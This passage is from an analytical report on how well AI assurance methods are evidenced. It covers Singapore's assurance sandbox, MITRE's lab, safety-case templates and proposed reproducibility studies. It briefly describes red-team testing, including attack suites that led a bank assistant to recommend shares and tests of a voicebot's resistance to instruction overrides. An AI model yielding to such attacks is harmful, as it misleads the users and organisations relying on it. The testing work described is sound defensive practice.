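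These are real problems, and the framework's questions about a project's purpose seem well suited to finding them. But everyone at the firm already knew that the tagging tool had failed, which made its faults easier to identify. An ordinary review might have reached the same conclusions. Kim and colleagues accept that one-off expert assessments may find similar issues, but argue that a standard method has other advantages, such as making systems easier to compare. The housing case is more promising because the agency still had time to act, but the researchers didn't follow up to see whether it did.

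The trial also left out much of what the framework is meant to assess. The researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they had little basis for grading outcomes. That might count as inadequate access on the framework's scale. The main text of the paper gives neither system an overall rating. The researchers interviewed no users of the tagging tool and nobody who needed housing. One housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions, and also had trouble with some of the questions because they were so far from the worker's usual way of thinking.

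Kim and colleagues also consulted two experts from large financial services companies, whom they found through professional contacts. Each saw a ten-minute presentation as part of a 90-minute interview. Both thought that experienced professionals could learn and apply the framework easily, but neither tried it. Their opinions are useful for spotting obvious gaps. For example, one expert pointed out that the framework would need a plan for updates as AI changes. But their opinions can't show whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade.

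### Singapore's pilot

In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, specialist outside firms tested generative AI applications that organisations had already deployed. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the pilot in February 2025. By May it involved 17 organisations and 16 testing firms. The firms had to test the whole application, not just the language model behind it. The pilot did not check how organisations managed their AI work, so it provides evidence mainly about choosing risks and testing for them.

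According to the AI Verify Foundation, 16 of the 17 applications were already live, although seven of these were trial versions or had a limited group of users. They included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, a bank's internal chatbot and an assistant for investigating money laundering. Since nearly all the organisations had already decided to launch, the pilot couldn't show much about whether early assurance prevents bad projects.

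Deciding what to test took considerable effort. The AI Verify Foundation reports that most deployers were concerned about accuracy and robustness, breaches of application-specific rules, and unsafe content. Ready-made benchmarks helped little with the first two because the right answer usually depended on the organisation's own documents and users. No public benchmark can show, for example, whether a summary of one hospital's reports leaves out a diagnosis. Most testers therefore wrote questions for the specific application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated conversations to cover unusual cases.

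A later test of a legal research tool shows why general test data can be misleading. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes the firm's work on LawNet AI, which answers lawyers' questions for the Singapore Academy of Law. Newer decisions can supersede older cases, so an answer may cite a real case and still be wrong. A small change in a question's wording can also change the correct answer. The benefits agency would have the same difficulty with repealed rules. The right answer to "How much can a claimant have in savings?" depends on the date and the household, so the tester has to include both in the question.

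### Case studies from the sandbox

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Each round of testing lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation reported in *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) that 30 applications had been tested by May 2026. That total appears to include the pilot, because the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

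Some of the new cases describe specific faults. The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes an assistant that answers employees' questions about insurance and other benefits at a Thai bank's technology company. The testing firm, Vulcan, combined 11 threats, 29 attack methods and four forms of language into 1,276 test cases. The assistant was supposed to give facts without recommendations, but it named shares to buy when a tester asked in Thai. It also showed bias against people from rural areas.

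Attacks in Thai written with the Roman alphabet succeeded less often than attacks in other forms. Vulcan found that the assistant hadn't understood many of the requests. A buyer who saw only the success rates might have mistaken this lack of understanding for safety. Attacks in ordinary Thai succeeded slightly more often than those in English, but with only 319 test cases in each form, a difference such as 10% versus 12% could easily be due to chance.

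The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes another case, which includes a retest. A Singapore medical school uses a simulated patient to teach students empathy and how to gather information. Knovel Engineering, the testing firm, asked it 29 clinical questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice. The tone made no difference to the simulated patient's behaviour, so a student who snapped at it would get much the same response as one who was kind. That is a serious fault in a tool for teaching empathy, and testing only for dangerous answers would have missed it.

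Knovel tested the voicebot again after the school made changes. The voicebot was better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, but updates had made its handling of English and Chinese less stable. This is direct evidence that testing led to at least one improvement. It doesn't show that the voicebot was better overall, because the foundation published no pass rates to weigh the gain against the loss.

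Favourable results are even harder to interpret without numbers. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*, Knovel tested AI agents that read invoices and match them with bank payments. It used about 100 documents, including some it had blurred or rotated, and concluded that the agents worked reliably, but the published case gives no error rate. Even if the agents had handled all 100 documents correctly, the true error rate could be up to 3% by the rule of three. At that rate, a company with 20,000 similar documents a year would have 600 errors.

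The cases do give some figures on effort. Knovel spent 30 days on the voicebot and 25 on the accounting agents, while the medical school spent about a week and the accounting company three days. If a tester charged £1,000 a day, 30 days would cost the benefits agency £30,000. The agency values each wrongful refusal at £2,000, so the work would have to prevent 15 of them to cover its cost. Some systems are also harder to test. The AI Verify Foundation reports that fixed limits on what testers could enter into a job-matching tool made it difficult to design effective tests.

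### Testing one's own method on volunteers

MITRE's staff tested MITRE's process, and members of the Carnegie Mellon team tested their own framework. A method's designers know what each question is for and can improvise when the instructions are unclear, so they will probably find it easier to use than other people would. They also decide what counts as a success. Their reports, even if accurate, are therefore weak evidence that others would get the same results.

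Singapore's testers were independent of the companies whose systems they tested, which is an improvement, but they often used their own tools and had a commercial interest in the results. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) lets testing firms try out their products and meet potential customers, and lets deployers showcase their efforts. The test results stay confidential unless the participants agree to share them, and the published cases need only include limited details, so a company can leave out its most embarrassing results. Singapore has since announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, which may help buyers find competent ones but won't make the results public.

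The participants were also volunteers. An organisation that invites outsiders to examine its system is likely to have more cooperative staff, and perhaps better records, than one that has to be forced to allow it. A method that works with volunteers may take much longer, or fail, when a manager doesn't want to answer questions.

None of the three programmes had a comparison group. Suppose ten benefits agencies volunteer to try MITRE's process, and their average number of wrongful refusals falls from 20 a year to 12. If the supplier released a better language model during the year, and wrongful refusals at similar agencies outside the pilot fell from 20 to 13, the process may have prevented only about one per agency. Without the other agencies' figures, the pilot's organisers might credit the process with preventing all eight.

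Some studies have compared individual techniques, such as two ways of analysing the hazards of the same fertiliser plant. These comparisons can show which technique finds more, but not whether organisations that complete a whole assurance process end up with better systems. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that finding this out would take a randomised study of several years, and they describe their own trial as early testing.

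### How much evidence other tools have

Even this kind of evidence is uncommon. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, including checklists, software and guides to documentation. Only 82 (36%) came with evidence that their creators had checked whether the tools were usable or effective.

The standard for evidence was low. A hypothetical case study counted, as did a test of whether a tool's code worked, so the share of tools with evidence from real use must be smaller than 36%. But the researchers looked for evidence in the publications that introduced the tools, so a tool that somebody else tested later could still count as having none. They report how closely two reviewers agreed about each tool's users and the stages it covered, but not how closely they agreed about the evidence.

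The review and the Carnegie Mellon framework share several authors, who cite the lack of evidence as a reason for their own trial. By the review's standard, that trial would place their framework among the better-supported third of tools, and MITRE's pilots would do the same for its process. The standard is low, so meeting it is little evidence that either method works.

The evidence also mostly concerns technical work. Of the 82 tools with some evidence, about 64 address the work of developers, nine address end users and eight address the communities a system affects. Just three cover both the decision whether a system is worth building and its monitoring after launch. Only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives affected communities a part in deciding whether a system is worth building. If the benefits agency wanted claimants to help decide whether to buy the assistant at all, it would have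 very few tested tools to choose from.

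## What can be reused, and what a research programme would study

Assessing an assistant properly takes weeks, so the benefits agency wants to reuse work from organisations that have already assessed a similar one. It needs to know which parts of an assessment still hold for a different system, and whether another team assessing the original system would have reached the same result.

### Repeatable, reproducible and reusable

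A process is repeatable if people can follow the same steps again. It is reproducible if different assessors who follow those steps reach the same result about the same system. An output of the process, such as a list of hazards, is reusable if it also serves a later assessment.

Robbins and colleagues call their process repeatable, which is the easiest of the three to achieve. Assessors can follow the same instructions and still give different ratings, or ratings that nobody can use. Two interviewers could follow every step of MITRE's interview and get different results if one spoke to the project manager, who worries about out-of-date answers, and the other to the head of policy, who worries about claimants' data.

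A result can also be reproducible without being reusable. Two laboratories might both find that 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong under the March rulebook, but the figure is of little use once the rules change in April.

How much assessors agree depends partly on what they have to judge. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from universities and industry rated security threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity level. This level matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 ratings.

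Agreement was lower in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were almost never more than one level apart. They tended to differ when the documents described a control, such as an automatic scan for weaknesses, but nothing showed that it had been switched on.

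*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports poor agreement among three experts who rated AI answers about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The experts agreed least about boundaries and ethical disclaimers, apparently because they held different views on what AI should do for patients. Clearer instructions would not settle that kind of disagreement. At the benefits agency, assessors would probably agree on whether an answer cites a current rule but disagree on how serious it is for a family to lose a month's rent.

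Giving a single rating for a team may hide disagreement among its assessors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a workbook in which assessors discuss contentious ratings and then keep the highest remaining estimate, to avoid understating a risk. This makes the result depend on the size of the team. If each assessor independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly rating a minor risk as High, a team of five has a 41% chance of doing so, unless discussion corrects the mistake.

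### What the agency could borrow

Some things are safer to reuse than others because their faults are easier to notice. If an interviewer reuses a question that doesn't apply, the manager says so and the interviewer moves on. But an agency that relies on a test result from elsewhere may skip a test it needed and never find out that the result didn't apply. The table lists reusable items from safest to riskiest.

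| What the agency borrows | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and templates | "Who updates the rulebook?" | The question wastes a minute |
| A taxonomy | MITRE's chart of assurance needs | Staff treat the chart as complete |
| A list of hazards | Caseworkers stop checking answers | The team stops looking when it reaches the end of the list |
| Test tools | Software that rewrites questions with common abbreviations | The agency's caseworkers use different abbreviations |
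| Test data | 500 questions with correct answers | The rules have changed, or developers have already tuned the assistant to these questions |
| Risk ratings | "Wrongful refusals: Moderate" | The other agency handles far fewer claims |
| Evidence of safety | Testers found ten wrong answers in 1,000 | The agency launches an assistant that makes many more mistakes |

One of MITRE's pilots produced a reusable tool and a result that may apply to only one product. To test an AI microscope for diagnosing cancer, the team wrote software that altered images to imitate poor focus, bad lighting, coloured distortion and darkened edges (MITRE, 2024). The AI had trouble identifying cells that might be cancerous in the altered images, and MITRE suggested refining the product before clinical use. Testers could use the same software on another microscope, because lenses go out of focus in much the same way,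 but they could not assume that its AI would have the same trouble or be free of it.

### The argument from a similar case

Suppose a neighbouring agency has assessed a similar assistant and judged its risk acceptable. The benefits agency can rely on that judgement only if three premises are true:

1. The new system resembles the old one in whatever produces the risk.
2. The features that people recorded about the two systems reveal that resemblance.
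3. The earlier judgement was right.

The first premise can fail even when the software is identical. Suppose the neighbouring agency's caseworkers use the same assistant and miss 4% of its wrong answers, so eight claimants a year lose out. If the benefits agency let claimants use the assistant directly, the claimants might believe 80% of the wrong answers. With the same number of questions and errors, 160 claimants a year would lose out.

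According to MITRE, the hospital robot could confirm a patient's identity from a wristband, a name and a date of birth. In a care home where residents wear no wristbands and some have dementia, the same robot might have no reliable way to confirm who someone is.

The second premise depends on what people record. MITRE's form for describing a case has no separate field for how many people use the system or how much they know about the subject. Two AI assistants that answer questions about benefits could therefore have almost identical records, even if one answers 40,000 questions a year from trained staff and the other a million from the public.

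A search of the records can also miss a useful case that looks different. In a pilot on systems that check identity documents, MITRE found that staff might rely too heavily on the automated result. The benefits agency has the same problem with its caseworkers. But one system analyses images at airports and the other answers questions about benefits, so a search by sector, application area or algorithm would probably not connect them.

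The third premise is hard to verify from the record alone. Under Ward and colleagues' protocol, interviewers upload their report to the repository of past cases before anyone measures the risks, so the report's ratings are mostly the owner's guesses. If the neighbouring agency rated wrongful refusals as Low because few claimants appealed, the record would preserve that mistake. If ten more agencies copied the rating, the repository would contain 11 matching cases that all rested on one agency's judgement.

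Ward and colleagues' method requires less of past cases than this argument does. Their interviewer presents a case and asks the owner whether its needs are relevant, so the case only has to suggest a good question. Even a mistaken rating might do that. The premises matter when somebody uses the old case as a reason to skip a test.

### MITRE's laboratory and its planned repository

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in March 2024, partly to build resources that assessors could use for many systems. The lab's main resources that year included these:

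| Resource | What it offers | How the benefits agency might use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Knowledge Base | A searchable collection of metrics, data sets, methods, tools and pointers to earlier investigations | To find a measure of how often the search retrieves the right rule |
| SIREN | A secure environment for building and testing applications based on language models | To try the assistant on invented claims |
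| Human-Centered AI Test Harness | Software that records how people respond to an AI system | To see whether caseworkers read the cited rule |
| ATLAS | A public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them | To plan a test with doctored letters |
| Assurance plan templates | Lists of required activities, with guidance and examples | To write its own plan |

Robbins and colleagues also list a guide to red teaming and a tool that helps government buyers process suppliers' answers. The lab had two rooms where researchers could watch people work with AI. MITRE wanted other organisations to copy the lab, and a healthcare lab based on its blueprint opened at the University of Massachusetts in April 2024.

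The repository of past cases was still "a future effort" when Ward and colleagues described it in October 2024. MITRE planned to develop two experimental search methods once the repository held more than 25 cases. One would use statistical text analysis to find similar descriptions, and the other would use a language model to compare whole cases.

A library of 25 cases is small, though it may be enough to start trying these methods. MITRE's form offers 16 sectors, six application areas and six types of algorithm. That makes 576 combinations even if each system uses only one type of algorithm, and at least 551 of them would have no case. Matching by sector alone would give an average of fewer than two cases per sector, so even the most similar case might not be very similar.

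By April 2026, MITRE's web page on AI assurance listed two lab tools, ATLAS and a software testing platform called Dioptra, but did not mention a repository of cases. MITRE may have kept one for its own staff, but an outside agency could not have planned to use it based on that page. The reusable products available to an outside agency were the interview script, the chart of needs and the catalogue of attacks.

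### Templates for safety cases

A safety case template gives writers a standard set of claims to support and suggests arguments and evidence for them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 papers and proposes four reusable patterns. Most of the team work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency.

| Pattern | Claim it helps to support | Possible claim at the benefits agency |
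|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | The system is safe within set limits, although testers are still finding hazards | Caseworkers can safely use the assistant for questions about savings |
| Marginal risk | The system is at least as safe as what it replaces | Caseworkers make no more wrongful refusals with the assistant than without it |
| Continuous evolution | The system remains acceptably safe after a change | The new language model makes no more mistakes than the old one |
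| Thresholds | The system stays within stated limits | Fewer than 2% of answers are wrong |

Lee and colleagues tried the marginal-risk pattern on a government system for judging suppliers' bids. Two people used to score each bid independently, and in the pilot the language model GPT-4o replaced one of them. Because nobody knows the "correct" score for a bid, the researchers compared how consistent the two arrangements were on 200 invented bids. Two people scored inconsistently 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a person and GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

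The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. If the percentages refer to bids, a gap of 0.2 percentage points among 200 bids is less than half a bid. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, since a person and a model could both favour well-written bids from poor suppliers.

The case study also misapplies the threshold, and anyone who copied it would repeat the mistake. The pattern requires the *difference* between the new and old arrangements to stay below a limit, but Lee and colleagues compared the model's whole inconsistency rate, 2.8%, with the 5% limit. By that test, an arrangement that was inconsistent 4.9% of the time would pass, although it would be over 60% worse than the old one.

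Lee and colleagues also include argument by analogy among the kinds of reasoning a case can use. In their example, developers infer that a new diagnostic tool is safe because it differs only in its interface from one that hospitals have used safely for two years, with the same model and data checks. They warn that such analogies weaken as systems diverge, but the inference may be too strong even in this example. When the benefits agency changed its assistant's interface to show the full text of each rule, the expected number of wrongful refusals fell from 20 a year to eight, and a different interface change could do as much harm as this one did good.

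*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, raises a broader concern about an earlier proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards. They value safety cases because engineers can fit the argument to a particular system and revise it throughout the system's life, and they argue that fixed rules would remove that advantage. They also warn of "paper safety", where people complete a document to confirm a decision they have already made.

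Templates don't have to lead to this, and Lee and colleagues intend theirs to be adapted and updated. The agency could safely use the marginal-risk pattern as a list of questions about what it is comparing the assistant with, on which tasks, and how much worse the assistant could be before the agency would reject it. The agency would still have to collect its own evidence and write its own argument.

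### Planting faults for rival methods to find

Researchers already know how to run studies that could reduce much of the uncertainty about these methods. The easiest would test whether one method finds more hazards than another.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) is a precedent for comparing methods experimentally. Researchers trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in fault trees, FMEA and STPA, then compared how well the methods identified safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective, followed by FMEA, but STPA also took the longest. The study does not show how much of STPA's advantage came from the extra time, or whether experienced engineers would get similar results.

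For AI, researchers could build a copy of the benefits assistant and plant 20 faults. Some would be in the software, such as a repealed page or a broken citation. Others would be in the description of the office, such as a daily target that leaves caseworkers no time to check answers. Each team would use one method, and all teams would have the same number of hours. Researchers would count the planted faults each team found and the false alarms it raised.

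A common rule of thumb gives the number of teams needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two methods:

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²,

where n is the number of teams using each method, s is the standard deviation of the teams' scores (roughly, how far they typically fall from the average), and d is the difference worth detecting. If s and d are both three faults, each method needs 16 teams. With three people per team working for two days, comparing two methods would take 192 person-days.

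Researchers can plant only the faults they can imagine, so the experiment could favour methods that find familiar problems. Taking some faults from real incidents would help. Researchers should also keep any genuine faults that the teams find by accident.

### Giving different assessors the same system

Measuring reproducibility requires several assessors to judge the same system separately. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, teams at two hospitals used the same form of FMEA. One listed 378 possible failures and judged 18 unacceptable, while the other listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. The results may differ because the hospitals did or because the teams used the method differently, so comparing them isn't enough to measure reproducibility.

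A manager who repeated MITRE's interview would learn from the first one and give fuller answers in the second. Researchers could instead brief actors to play the manager, all with the same facts and the same reluctance to mention a bad demonstration, and then compare the assessors' lists of needs, ratings and advice on whether to launch.

Simple agreement can be misleading when most risks get the same rating. Suppose two assessors each rate eight of 100 risks as High and the rest as Low, but only two risks are on both lists of High risks. They agree on 88 of the 100, yet they mostly disagree about which risks are serious. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

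κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here, chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.853, so κ = (0.88 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.18. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a real example from *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge scored 57 interactions with AI twice. The two scorings gave the same risk level 88% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.16.

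Disagreement over ratings would matter less if assessors still gave the same advice. For example, two assessors might rate wrongful refusals differently but both advise the agency to display the full rule.

### Checking forecasts against incidents

Assessors could all agree and still be wrong, so researchers also need to compare the assessors' forecasts with what happens. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identify with the hazards people report over a system's lifetime. It notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead.

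The hospital study of two antibiotics, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, shows how this could work and why it is difficult. Researchers searched three years of incident reports and found 22 relevant ones. The analysis teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them, and seven of the other nine involved missed doses. But 22 reports are too few for a precise estimate, and some team members may already have known about the incidents, which happened before or around the time of the analysis.

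In a better study, assessors would record numerical forecasts with dates before launch and give them to someone who could not alter them. For the benefits assistant, a forecast might be "eight wrongful refusals in the first year, after controls". The forecasts should cover the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls. Otherwise, a forecast that prompts the agency to fix a problem will look wrong when the harm doesn't happen. Experts would then decide a sample of claims again, because appeals would reveal only some of the wrongful refusals.

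Checking whether assessors' probabilities are generally reliable requires comparing them with outcomes across many systems. Suppose assessors at 30 organisations each name ten harms that they think have a 10% chance of happening within a year. If they are right and the harms are independent, about 30 of the 300 should happen, and almost certainly between 20 and 40. If 60 happen, the assessors have been far too optimistic. MITRE's repository would also need this information about predictions and outcomes before anyone could trust its ratings.

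### A trial of assured and comparable systems

To learn whether a whole assurance process reduces harm, researchers could recruit agencies that are about to introduce similar assistants and choose at random which of them will use the process. The other agencies should get the same funding for ordinary testing. Otherwise, the trial might show only that spending 30 days checking an assistant helps, whatever the method. People who don't know which agencies used the process would then count wrongful refusals.

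Randomising offices within one agency would be cheaper but wouldn't work well, because the offices all share the same assistant. If the process led someone to repair the rulebook, claimants at every office would benefit, including the control offices.

Suppose agencies average 20 wrongful refusals a year, with a standard deviation of ten, and the process prevents six of them. By the same rule of thumb, each group in the trial would need about 45 agencies.

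However, many agencies might not finish the assurance process. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that, over six months, staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics for risk assessment, completed eight and dropped seven because participants had no time. If the same share of agencies completed the assurance process, the average reduction would fall from six refusals to about 2.5, and each group would need about 250 agencies. Researchers couldn't solve this by leaving out the agencies that gave up, because those are probably the busiest or worst organised.

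Researchers could reduce the number of agencies they need by paying for staff time and by counting wrongful refusals in the year before the trial. If agencies' figures for the two years have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier year cuts the required number by almost two-thirds, to about 16 agencies per group if all of them finish the trial or 90 if most don't.

If too few agencies would accept random selection, researchers could compare volunteers with similar agencies that didn't use the process, though that evidence would be weaker. Either way, it makes sense to run the smaller studies first, because if assessors who follow the process disagree about what to fix, a large trial would average the effects of very different treatments.

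### What public programmes pay for

Existing public programmes could support parts of this work, though their stated aims lie mostly elsewhere.

| Study | Nearest public work | What somebody would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Rival methods and planted faults | The UK's AI Security Institute uses fault trees and STPA to map risks from autonomous AI | A comparison of how much each method finds |
| Agreement between assessors | Singapore's sandbox arranges for outside firms to test applications | A second firm that tests the same application without seeing the first firm's results |
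| Forecasts and incidents | MITRE planned a repository of assessed cases | A record of what happened after each launch |
| Trial of assured systems | The UK's AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports new assurance methods | Random selection, a comparison group and several years of funding |

The UK government announced the £11 million fund in September 2025 and planned to open its first round in spring 2026. The fund is for new ways to deal with risks from highly capable AI, so a comparison of older methods might not fit its purpose. Such a comparison would be cheap, since at £1,000 a day the 192 person-days in the planted-fault experiment would cost less than 2% of the fund.

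The government is also bringing together professional bodies and others to write a code of ethics and define the skills that assessors need. It considered certifying assurance processes but judged the market too immature, partly because a certificate might imply a consensus about good practice that doesn't exist. Studying how far assessors agree would help it judge when such a consensus has formed.

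The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* comes closer to the proposed studies. The institute works on the science of testing, relates test results to real-world risks, and compares AI with human performance. But it concentrates on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, for which there are few incidents to check forecasts against. A benefits assistant would be a better test of a forecasting method, because its mistakes are frequent enough to count.

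*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) urges the US Defense Department to treat testing as a process that begins early in a system's life, not as a single event. Both writers are MITRE staff who support the department's testing office. Records from repeated tests would let researchers see when a forecast began to go wrong.

Civilian officials have asked for a broader effort, a national network of assurance laboratories that would share what they learned. Speakers called for it in June 2024 at a meeting MITRE convened of more than 150 people from over 20 federal agencies. According to MITRE's summary of the meeting, agencies have no good way to assess how consequential an AI system is, and therefore how much assurance it needs, which would soon become a problem for such a network.

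Aviation has a standard that requires the most dangerous failures to be the rarest. For AI, Ward and colleagues found more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports, but no standardised approach. One agency might therefore spend £30,000 testing a tool that summarises meetings, while another uses only a checklist to assess a tool that can stop people's benefits.

A standard could sort systems into levels of assurance by how badly they could hurt someone, how many people they affect and whether anyone can reverse the damage. A meeting summariser might need a short checklist. An assistant for caseworkers might need marked answers and practice claims, and an agent that can stop payments might need outside review as well. Officials could agree on these levels now, but they would be guessing at how much protection each one provides. They would need trials that compare different amounts of assurance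 on similar systems to base the levels on evidence.
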